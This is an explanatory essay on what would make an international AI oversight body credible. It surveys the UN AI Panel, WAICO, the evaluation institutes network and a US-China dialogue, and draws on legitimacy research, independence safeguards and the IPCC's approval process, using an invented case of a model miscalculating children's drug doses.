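# What would make an international AI oversight body credible: independence, inclusion and the participation of the United States and China

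## What would an international AI body do, and which ones exist?

An international AI oversight body is an organisation through which several countries study, test or supervise artificial intelligence together. Governments and the United Nations have set up a handful of such bodies since 2024, and scholars have proposed many more. The case for having one starts from the fact that a few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, while people almost everywhere use it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the compute (processing power) in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. The government of a small country can regulate what its own citizens buy, but it usually can't find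 out what happens inside the company that made the product, and it has little to bargain with.

"Oversight" covers very different kinds of work, and a body that is credible in one might not be in another. *International AI Institutions*, a review of the proposals, sorts them into seven models, from scientific consensus-building to the enforcement of restrictions. Two of these, joint research and the distribution of benefits, fall outside oversight because they concern building AI and sharing its benefits. The other models cover five jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, testing models, collecting incident reports, and verifying that states or companies keep their commitments.

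An invented case helps distinguish these. A company in a country with a large AI industry releases a general-purpose model and sells access to it in a hundred countries. In one of them, which has no AI laboratory, a chain of rural clinics uses the model to help nurses calculate children's drug doses. The model does this well in English, but in the local language it confuses two units of measurement. Before anybody notices, sixty children have received overdoses and several have died. The health minister wants to know what went wrong, whether it is happening elsewhere, and whether the company will really fix it.

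### Five jobs and the access each one needs

Assessing the science requires the least access. A panel of experts reads published research and tells governments how far they can rely on it. The UN General Assembly gave its own panel this task, "synthesizing and analyzing existing research", in a resolution quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. Such a panel needs scientists who are willing to serve and published research to read. If every developer refused to cooperate, it could still produce a report, but the report would be less complete because developers leave much of what they know about their models unpublished. At a July 2026 policy forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants complained that outsiders see little of how frontier developers manage risk internally, beyond the documents the companies choose to publish.

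In the clinic case, a panel like this might have warned a year earlier that models make more mistakes in languages with little written training text, but it would have had nothing to tell the minister about this particular model.

Standards are written agreements on how to do something, such as how to test a product before selling it for medical use. The people who draft them need to know how developers actually work, which in practice means that company engineers sit on the committee. Then somebody has to adopt the result, since a standard has little force until a legislature builds it into law or a buyer puts it into a contract. (European standards bodies are doing the legal kind now, in support of the EU's AI Act.)

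What a committee can agree on also depends on its members. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares several possible groupings. It suggests safety thresholds for frontier models as a topic for like-minded governments, because a threshold reflects how much risk people will accept. For a group that includes both the United States and China, it suggests less contentious topics, such as plans for incident response and recovery. A standard requiring companies to test a model in every language in which they sell it for medical use would have helped the clinics. The harmed country would have wanted that requirement but probably had nobody to send to argue for it.

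A tester needs access to the model, ideally before release, and enough compute and technical help to test it properly, so the company must consent. Even the US government depends on that consent. Tanner and colleagues report that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days of access before release, and that it expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's evaluation institute, relies on agreements it has had with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. An international tester would be in a weaker position than CAISI. It would need consent from the company and very likely from the company's home government too, since the same order has officials decide through a classified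 process which models count as frontier models.

Testers also can't publish everything. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators be open about a test's purpose and method but hold back sensitive material, such as questions about chemical or biological weapons, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Somebody could misuse this material, and it would spoil the test if it leaked into a model's training data. Outsiders therefore have to take part of the result on trust, because they can't rerun a secret test the way they can look up the studies behind a scientific report.

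A useful test for the clinics would have needed people who speak the local language and know something about children's medicine, as well as the clinics' own software. Another paper that AISI describes, from Singapore's institute, discusses how to test the whole system that people use as well as the underlying model. A mix-up of units might well appear only when the model is used with the form that the nurse fills in.

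A body that collects incident reports needs accounts from the people who saw the harm, and then the company's logs, so that it can match a complaint to a version of the model. It relies on many people to disclose things that embarrass them or expose them to a lawsuit. It also needs a shared definition of an incident. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, provides for public reporting across four categories of risk, and Tanner and colleagues note that New York and California have coordinated their definitions. Participants in the forum worried that figures gathered by different methods could not be meaningfully compared.

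Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks the UN could do this. She suggested to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that countries share the work of detecting incidents instead of each building its own surveillance system. This would help the minister because a single clinic that sees sick children will suspect the nurse, but reports of the same confusion of units from clinics in two other countries would point to the model.

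However, reports from users will not catch everything. The forum also discussed a recent breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, which happened while OpenAI was testing unreleased models. Those models had no customers who could have reported the breach.

Verification means checking whether a state or company is doing what it said it would do. Suppose the company promises to withdraw the faulty version everywhere, and its home government promises to hold it to that. Four months later, a clinic in yet another country reports the same error. To find out whether the company broke its promise, inspectors need records of which version it served to which customer. They also need a way to confirm that the records are genuine, such as visiting the data centre or interviewing staff alone. If the company had instead promised, for example, not to train a model above a certain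 size, inspectors would have to establish how much compute it used and for what purpose. The company can't be the only source for any of this, since it is the party under suspicion.

This is why verification requires much more trust than a scientific report. The company has to trust the inspectors with its trade secrets. Its home government has to trust them too, and because some of these companies also supply national security agencies, it could suspect an inspector from a rival state of spying. Everyone else has to believe, without seeing most of the evidence, that nobody deceived or pressured the inspectors. A government that dislikes a scientific report can ignore it, and a sceptical reader can check the references. But when inspectors accuse a company of a breach in a building that nobody else may enter, neither has much evidence for judging the accusation.

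### Legitimacy, independence and inclusiveness

People who argue about whether a body deserves trust tend to run three properties together.

An international body has *legitimacy* when those it addresses believe that it holds its authority rightly and that they should respect that authority even when a decision goes against them. The last part matters most, because a company that obeys only the rulings it likes has not accepted the body's authority.

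*Independence* is a body's ability to reach and publish conclusions without control by a government, company or funder.

*Inclusiveness* is how far those affected by a body's work can join it and influence its agenda and decisions.

The clinic case supplies an example of each without the other two. Take the medicines regulator in the company's home country, and suppose that it takes orders from a minister and gives foreigners no say. It is neither independent nor inclusive, yet drug firms and patients at home generally accept its rulings, including the ones they lose, because their own parliament set it up. (The clinics' patients have no such reason. Legitimacy always belongs to a particular audience, and a body can have it in one country and lack it next door.)

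If a dozen retired doctors and computer scientists investigated the overdoses with money from their own endowment, they would be independent, because nobody could stop them publishing. But nobody in the harmed country would have chosen them or be able to put a question on their agenda, and the company would see no reason to follow their recommendations.

A third investigation might be a conference at which all hundred governments have a seat, help set the agenda and must approve the final text line by line. That is about as inclusive of governments as a body can be, but it isn't independent, because the company's home government can block any sentence it dislikes. The families may reasonably conclude that the text is a bargain between states and feel no duty to accept it.

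*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates groups of governments on expertise separately from legitimacy. The governments that signed the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by the United States and a group of its partners, score high on expertise and low on legitimacy. Adding China raises legitimacy to medium and lowers responsiveness from high to medium, while expertise stays high. These ratings are one paper's judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a body can know its subject very well without persuading most of the world that it should be the one to decide.

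### What exists in December 2026

The existing international bodies can assess, convene, advise and, in one case, pass warnings between two governments, but none can compel a developer to do anything. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, have their hands on "the brakes".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) does the first of the five jobs. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and in February 2026 appointed its 40 members, who serve for three years and report annually, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. It "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UN News'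 *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Researchers at Umeå University already dispute how independent it is.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in the same resolution, is a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and campaigners. All 193 UN member states may attend, and 163 sent delegations to the first session in Geneva in July 2026, by Stokel-Walker's count. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has so far authorised no others.

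The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Chinese initiative with its headquarters in Shanghai. It is an intergovernmental organisation, meaning a standing body that states create by agreement. It covers only civilian AI, and its work is mainly training, sharing technology and coordinating rules and standards. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in July 2026, and it takes effect once three have ratified it. China was the first to ratify it, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

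The network of national AI safety and security institutes comes closest to the practical work of testing. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China is not among the ten members AISI lists, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

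The network's main product so far is a guide to best practice, completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It tells outside evaluators how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full capabilities and keep records. The guide is a sensible contribution to standards, but the network itself does not inspect models. Individual institutes do the testing, on terms they have agreed with companies in their own countries. Members also still represent their governments when they meet. The American member, CAISI, is part of the US standards agency, NIST, which stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

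The last item on the list is a dialogue between the United States and China. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for communicating about incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them only to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

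The health minister could use little of what these bodies offer. The UN AI Panel could discuss the overdoses in its next annual report if researchers had published on them by then. Her delegation could describe them in New York in May. WAICO might train her officials if her country joined. The institutes in the network know how to look for such an error, but her country has no institute among them. The incident channel runs between Washington and Beijing. She would have to ask the company, or the government that hosts it, for the records of the faulty version, and either could refuse.

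## What leads people and governments to accept an international body's authority?

Suppose an international body did have the right to demand the company's records, and its inspectors concluded that the company had kept selling the faulty model. The company's home government could order the company to stop, or it could call the inspectors biased and do nothing, since no international police force would make it act. The outcome would then depend a lot on whether the government, its voters and the company thought the body had any right to decide.

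### Procedure and performance

Most research on this question goes back to a distinction that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew when he asked what could justify the European Union's authority. It could be justified because people take part in the EU's decisions, or because those decisions solve their problems. Scharpf was asking what ought to justify authority, but later researchers used his distinction to study what people actually believe. They usually call the two sides procedure and performance.

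Procedure covers who takes part in a decision and how openly the body reaches it. In the clinic case, the families might ask whether anyone from their country worked on the investigation and whether they can read the evidence. Performance covers the results and how fairly they are distributed. Here, the questions are whether the overdoses stopped and whether the rural clinics got a corrected model as soon as hospitals in rich countries did. Tallberg and Zürn, in *The legitimacy and legitimation of international organizations*, look at both, and also at how much authority the organisation has.

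Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, divided procedure and performance each into democratic, technocratic (expert and efficient) and fair qualities, and tested all six. They thought the two categories alone were too crude. Earlier researchers had tended to equate procedure with democracy and performance with effectiveness, although a committee of experts can make a procedure more competent and an organisation that monitors elections produces a democratic result.

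Between September and November 2016, the researchers surveyed 5,721 people through online panels in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, with 1,358 to 1,586 people in each country. They asked about the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Some people first read a short statement saying the organisation had one of the six qualities, for example that the IMF "responds on time to financial crises". A control group read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the statement is the likely cause of any difference between a group's average rating and the control group's.

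All six statements raised confidence.

| Quality | What the statement claimed | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic performance | The organisation is good for democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Technocratic procedure | It takes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| Democratic procedure | It takes decisions in the open | 0.425 |
| Fair performance | It spreads benefits equally | 0.383 |
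| Technocratic performance | It solves the problem | 0.368 |
| Fair procedure | It gives an equal say in decisions | 0.256 |

Half a point is a modest shift, but it is about as large as the gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF among people who had read nothing. The order of the groups means little, because the researchers compared each group with the control group and not with the other groups. The findings still count against the view that people care only about results, or only about procedure.

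The claim of an equal say did the least for confidence, so a perfectly equal voting system may win less public support than its advocates hope. However, Dellmuth and colleagues cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia special privileges in decisions.

The pattern also changed from one field to another. For the IMF, every statement except the one about an equal say had a clear effect. For the UN's work on conflict, only the two democratic statements did, and for its work on climate, none did. One explanation is that people judge an organisation more strictly the more it can bind them. The IMF has far-reaching authority, while the UN climate convention has very little. If that's right, people would judge a panel that only writes reports on AI as leniently as the climate convention, but would be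 stricter with a body that had the right to inspect data centres. This is only one of five explanations the researchers offer, though. Another is that the survey came less than a year after governments signed the Paris Agreement on climate change, when many people may already have made up their minds.

Confidence is also weaker than legitimacy. No participant in the experiment had to say whether their government should comply with an IMF decision against their own country.

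Minatti (2024), in *Legitimate governance in international politics*, makes the more basic criticism that current approaches fix the list of "sources" of legitimacy in advance and treat changes in what audiences expect as happening outside the process they study. This seems a fair worry about AI in particular, because hardly anyone can have a settled idea of what a proper inspection of an AI company looks like, and the first body to carry one out may well shape what people expect of the next.

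### Leaders can talk a body down

Most people learn about an international organisation from politicians, campaigners and sometimes its own press office, rather than by reading its rules. In the conclusion to *Legitimacy Politics*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) report that citizens notice when these elites publicly praise or criticise an organisation, and adjust their opinions of it.

The two researchers tested this in January 2015 on 9,673 online panel members in Britain (3,270), Germany (3,268) and the United States (3,135). Each statement came from a group of national governments, civil society organisations (such as campaign groups) or the international organisation itself. It praised or criticised either how democratic the organisation was or how well it solved problems. People answered about the UN, the IMF, the World Trade Organization and a regional body (the EU for Europeans and the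 North American Free Trade Agreement for Americans).

Criticism lowered confidence by 0.277 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and praise raised it by 0.240. Messages about procedure had as much effect as messages about performance. The researchers conclude that confidence is easier to lower than to raise, but the two effects differ by less than 0.04 of a point. The difference also seems to come from what the organisations said about themselves. People lost confidence in an organisation when it admitted to a fault but did not gain confidence when it praised itself. When governments or civil society organisations spoke, praise had a somewhat larger effect than criticism.

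A well-designed body can therefore still lose public confidence if leaders criticise it. Criticism lowered confidence by about as much as the weakest of the six qualities raised it in the 2016 experiment, and by about half as much as the strongest did. The comparison is rough because the two surveys covered different sets of countries. But leaders can repeat their criticism often, to people who will never hear how the body appoints its inspectors. The body can't repair the damage by advertising its own merits, so it needs others to defend it. Praise from civil society organisations raised confidence by 0.356.

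Leaders have limited influence over public opinion, though. Criticism from governments reduced support only among people who identified with a party in power, and its effect grew with their trust in that government. A hostile American president could probably turn his own supporters against an AI body but would persuade few of his opponents. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, find that citizens' views of international organisations vary by country, organisation and period, but have not declined over the long run despite years of public criticism.

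Some of what people think of international organisations has little to do with their design or speeches about them, and the founders of an AI body cannot change it. Wais and Dellmuth (2026), in *The Paradox of the Wealthy*, propose that people judge their area's economic decline against how wealthy it used to be, and that this affects their trust in global governance.

### Whom do people trust to govern AI?

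The experiments above concern organisations that have existed for decades. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes a survey about AI by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between January and April 2025, Pew asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States whether they trusted various governments and the EU to regulate AI effectively.

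In the median country, 55% trusted their own country to do this, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust varied widely between countries. In France, 21% trusted the United States and 17% China. In Nigeria, 79% trusted each of them, but only 46% trusted Nigeria itself. South Africans and Indonesians trusted China more than they trusted the United States. Only 13% of Americans trusted China, and they trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%).

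If an oversight body seemed to be a tool of the United States or China, people in much of the world would therefore distrust it from the start, though different publics would do so in each case. The EU's score is more encouraging, because it shows that a group of states can earn about as much trust on AI as people give their own governments. Even outside the EU, a median of 48% trusted it on AI.

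These answers may have little to do with AI. People who viewed a regulator favorably in general were more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57% of those who liked the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12% of those who did not. Awareness of AI was also low in some of the countries with the most trusting respondents. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI, but only 14% had heard or read a lot about AI.

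Pew did not survey people in China or ask about any global body, so its results don't show what a Kenyan or a German would think of an organisation that included both the United States and China. Pew also asked about regulating AI "effectively", which concerns competence. Someone might think a foreign government would regulate AI very well and still deny that it had any right to do so.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, address the question of an international body more directly. In December 2025 they ran a choice experiment with 14,239 members of online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 people in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random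 in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally.

Safety mattered most to respondents, and a proposal that put it first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that favoured innovation. People also preferred international rules to national ones, but this effect was only about a quarter as large. The preference came from five of the seven countries. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, especially for military AI. Public support for international rules is therefore weakest in the United States and China, the countries whose participation would matter most.

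Across the seven countries together, though, people rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale, so this doesn't amount to public opposition. Lundgren and Tallberg also estimated support for whole packages, and the combination of safety, government authority and international rules did fairly well in China, Europe and the United States. The Chinese and American governments could probably join such a body without strong public opposition, but they wouldn't be responding to popular demand.

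The experiment gives only weak grounds for expecting a serious accident to create demand for an international body. People who saw AI as risky had a much stronger preference for safety, but their views on national and international rules differed less from everybody else's. People who preferred international rules tended to believe in working with other countries even if it means giving up some sovereignty. After an accident, a frightened public might be just as happy with a strict national regulator.

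The online panels missed many people with little schooling, and in India, South Africa and Britain the researchers had to give some of the few they did reach about sixteen or seventeen times the average weight. About 39% of respondents failed a rather demanding attention check, although excluding them did not change the main results. The bigger limitation is that respondents saw only the phrase "international level" and did not learn who would belong to the body, who would pay for it or what it could order their country to do. Majority support for international rules might shrink quickly once people heard that foreign inspectors would visit a laboratory in their own country.

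### Do governments join out of interest?

A sceptic could say that all this research surveys the wrong people, because governments decide whether to join international organisations, and they join for the benefits. The 29 states that signed the WAICO agreement did not need their publics to believe in WAICO's authority. A country without an AI industry may simply want the training and technology on offer, and a country with one may want to help write the standards. On this view, members will stay if the benefits are large enough, and fair procedures will not keep them otherwise.

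Self-interest probably explains most of why states join an international body. Legitimacy helps more in explaining what they do after joining. Suppose a company's home government joins an inspection body because membership reassures foreign buyers and helps the company's sales. If the inspectors then find against the company, the government has a short-term interest in rejecting the finding, but a belief that the inspectors had the right to decide would give it a reason to comply.

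The sceptic can reply that a government may put up with a bad decision to keep the benefits of membership. This explains many cases without appealing to legitimacy, but it fails when a single decision requires a government to give up more than it gains from membership. A scientific panel will hardly ever make such a demand, but a body that verified limits on frontier AI might, for example by telling a government that its leading company had to stop a training run. How much legitimacy matters therefore depends largely on how much those who must carry out the body's decisions would have to give up.

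*Domestic Politics and International Organizations* (Bowen, Broz and Schneider, 2025) shows, in an application to trade policy, that international organisations can never fully deal with the harm countries do to one another as long as sovereignty comes first. Even well-informed self-interest would leave some of that harm in place. The trade model doesn't settle whether legitimacy could persuade states to give up more sovereignty.

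Public opinion can also change what is in a government's interest. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse write that public confidence in an organisation helps to keep member states active and encourages them to follow its rules. Without it, countries may pull back, set up alternatives or leave. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the EU against the advice of their government, which thought staying was in the national interest. This reply works best for democracies. It is much weaker for China, where voters can't remove the government, so we can't infer much from it about whether China would stay in a body that ruled against it.

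Governments also complain about unfairness. According to Dellmuth and colleagues, the International Criminal Court has low legitimacy among many African governments because they think it holds African leaders to a different standard from everyone else. It is hard to tell how much of this complaint is belief and how much is self-interest, since a leader who fears prosecution has a reason to call the court unfair. But the accusation would be harder to sustain against a body that treated its members alike.

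### Does a technical agency need the public?

A second doubt is whether a technical body needs much public support. Most people couldn't name the organisation that coordinates radio frequencies between countries, but their phones still work. An agency that compares ways of testing AI models might also attract little public attention. Its daily work would rely on scientists, officials and companies, whose trust depends on other things, such as how it protects their secrets.

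An academic tradition supports this hope. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025) write in *Public opinion and international organizations* that scholars long assumed the public had little interest in foreign affairs unless it felt directly threatened. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold coined the term "permissive consensus" for a situation in which people enjoy the benefits of international cooperation and take little interest in how organisations make policy. The climate result in the 2016 experiment is at least compatible with this idea, since no statement about the UN's qualities changed anyone's confidence much.

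However, AI is already much less obscure than radio frequencies. Across the countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, and another 47% had heard or read a little. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited about its growing use, while 16% were more excited than concerned. The older scholars made an exception for people who feel threatened by a technology.

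An agency that few people have heard of is still vulnerable to political attack, because the politician who attacks it may be the first to give people an opinion of it. The evidence that opinions of little-known bodies are easier to change is mixed. In the 2015 experiment, messages changed opinions of the IMF and the World Trade Organization more often than opinions of the better-known EU. But they also changed opinions of the UN, which most people know, and respondents who knew more about international organisations reacted much like those who knew less.

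The best reply to this doubt is again that a body needs wider acceptance once it has power. The network of AI institutes can probably go on comparing benchmarks for years without anyone outside the field caring how it votes. If one of its tests could keep a popular model off the market, the company would complain, its users would hear about it, and at least one government would have a reason to call the test unfair. The network would then need people who had never thought about it to accept its authority, and it would be late to start opening its meetings and explaining its methods.

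## How is such a body kept independent of governments, and how independent is the UN's AI panel?

Governments create international bodies, pay for them and can close them, yet they sometimes set up bodies that could embarrass them. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained why in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998). States want such an organisation to be centralised, because a permanent office saves them from arranging every meeting afresh, and independent, within limits that the states have set.

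An independent organisation can give two rival governments information that both believe, or settle a dispute that neither would let the other settle. A demand that would look like bullying from a single state can also become acceptable when it comes from such an organisation, an effect Abbott and Snidal call "laundering". For example, a country in financial trouble may accept spending conditions from the IMF more readily than from the US Treasury.

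In the clinic case, the company's home government might itself want an independent inspector. If the corrected model is safe, an outside inspector might convince people abroad, few of whom would believe the government's own ministry. This only works if the government can't dictate the finding, which it will be most tempted to do when the finding is bad. Abbott and Snidal acknowledge that states can interfere with an organisation, restructure it or dissolve it.

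In *The Independence of International Organizations* (2006), Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson tried to measure how independent international organisations are. They divided independence into autonomy (working without interference from states), neutrality (not favouring one member over another) and delegated authority (having real tasks to carry out). Their measure used three features of an organisation's design: how members take decisions, particularly whether one member can block the rest; whether a secretariat has powers of its own; and whether there is a procedure for settling disputes. They applied it to regional economic organisations and found that their independence varied widely.

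The measure relies on formal design, so it can miss informal influence, such as a director who phones a minister before publishing anything. It also suits trade organisations better than scientific panels, which don't settle disputes. For a body that assesses AI, it's more useful to ask where somebody could apply pressure.

### Where governments can apply pressure

The simplest way to influence a report is to choose who writes it. A government can do this without finding an expert who will lie, by nominating one who sincerely thinks the risks are overblown or whose laboratory depends on state grants. This is harder when one party proposes names against published criteria and another appoints them. A stricter rule is to exclude anyone with current ties to government or industry. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends this for the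 UN's main expert committee, excluding current employees and well-paid consultants but not former employees. The proposal would still allow up to three people with industry ties in each of the working groups under the committee, because companies know so much about AI that outsiders don't.

Once appointed, experts' independence depends on how long they serve and who decides whether they can stay longer. Judges of the International Criminal Court serve nine years and generally cannot be re-elected, so they don't have to worry about keeping their seats. Experts on short, renewable terms have a reason to please whoever can reappoint them.

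In 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have Robert Watson replaced as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The next year the US government backed another candidate, and Watson lost his bid for a second term. The memo may have made no difference, since the administration had its own disagreements with Watson, but every later chair could see the risk of annoying a large member country.

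Donors can influence a body less openly, through its funding. Compulsory membership dues are the safest source, because a member can't easily attach conditions to them. Voluntary gifts are riskier, especially if they are earmarked, meaning that the body can spend them only on a purpose the donor has chosen. In 2020–21 compulsory dues covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget. If a body relies on gifts, donors can steer it without threatening anybody, because its staff will work on the subjects they have money for. Great powers have also withdrawn their funds altogether. The usual protections are to pool gifts in one fund, ask for pledges covering several years and publish the amounts.

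Most experts on a panel have other jobs, so they depend on the secretariat, the permanent staff who arrange meetings, collect evidence and may write first drafts. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, but it doesn't address the interests of the office that employs them. An official who helps draft a chapter on whether the UN should coordinate AI policy might reasonably hope the answer is yes. One protection is to have drafting staff answer to the experts on content, whoever pays their salaries.

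A government that controls the agenda can keep the body from studying a question at all, so it may never need to change a finding. But this control can also be useful. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, governments invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, and the result became one of the panel's best-known reports. Morse and colleagues hope for a similar benefit in AI, since governments are more likely to use work they consider relevant. A body can get much of this benefit by letting governments request topics while its experts also choose their own.

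That leaves approval of the text, where pressure is most direct and the climate panel has the longest experience.

### The climate panel's line-by-line approval

IPCC authors spend years writing chapters that run to thousands of pages, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Few ministers will read the chapters, so the authors also write a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. At a final meeting, government delegates go through this summary and must reach consensus on every line. Authors attend and can object to wording that contradicts the chapters. The governments accept the chapters as a whole without negotiating each sentence.

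The case for this procedure is that it gives governments a stake in the result. A delegation that has agreed to a sentence can't easily call it propaganda at the next climate negotiation. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to the people meant to use them. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

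The case against government approval is that any one government can withhold it. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, wrote in an open letter that year that delegates would approve the matching part of the summary only after removing whatever made any single government uncomfortable. That meant deleting almost 75% of the text. Stavins accepted that the delegates were doing their job, and the chapter itself remained, but most politicians and journalists read only the summary. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

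It is hard to say how much government approval adds to the acceptance of the IPCC's reports, because there is no second climate panel that works without it. The acceptance doesn't always last. The US government approved the IPCC's summaries in 2013 and 2014, but in 2017, under a different president, it announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. The effect on speed is clearer. Oweke puts an assessment cycle at six to seven years for the IPCC and three for IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity. An AI report that took six years would describe models that nobody used any more. Approval accounts for only part of each cycle, since much of the time goes on reviewing drafts.

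Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise for AI. A council of 40 states would vote on each annual report, and changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 states if all 40 voted. A government that disliked a sentence could add a footnote of dissent but could not delete it on its own. Fourteen states voting together could still block the whole report. The UN General Assembly gave governments no vote on the text of its AI panel's reports.

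### How the UN AI Panel got its members

The UN General Assembly set up the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Negotiators tightened the text considerably before it was adopted. According to Morse and colleagues, the first draft would have had the Secretary-General appoint 20 experts and choose their two chairs. In the final version, the Assembly appoints 40 members, who elect their own chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing one. A later draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final resolution requires them to do so and to keep their disclosures up to date. It also bars UN employees from membership and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

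Recruitment was open, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. But the Secretary-General's office made the decisive choice. The resolution asked António Guterres to recommend 40 people for 40 seats, so the Assembly could accept or reject his list but had no extra candidates to choose from. It also had little time, because Guterres announced the list on 4 February 2026 and the members' terms began on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

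This arrangement makes it hard for one government to pick or veto a member openly, but it also makes a lot depend on the Secretary-General. Governments choose the Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto their choice. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that Guterres is stepping down after a decade. His successor would draw up the next list.

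Panel members have modest job security. All 40 terms end together in February 2029, and the resolution does not specify whether members can serve again, so anyone who hopes to has a reason to stay on good terms with the next Secretary-General. The Assembly may decide even sooner whether to continue the panel, during the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that first called for the panel. The panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year, so governments could read it before deciding whether to keep the panel.

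All members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised as a UN expert not to take instructions from any government or other source. Their other jobs make this promise harder to assess. Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main posts are at large US technology companies, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. They come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so a limit based on nationality doesn't capture their ties to US companies. The limit of two members per affiliation is also loose, since on its own it would let 20 companies fill the panel.

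Four of the panel's 40 members can't control it, and these four know things about frontier AI that most professors don't. But the UN could have been stricter. The EU's AI Act requires the experts on the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any AI provider.

Some members also have close ties to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian member, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the appointments, and Digital Watch reports that it was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Such posts don't prove that these members take orders from governments, and a panel without them would probably know less about how governments use AI. But serving in a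 "personal capacity" is largely a promise these members make, since their jobs tie them to governments.

### Who pays for it, staffs it and writes its rules

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without them, but doesn't say how much each gave or on what conditions.

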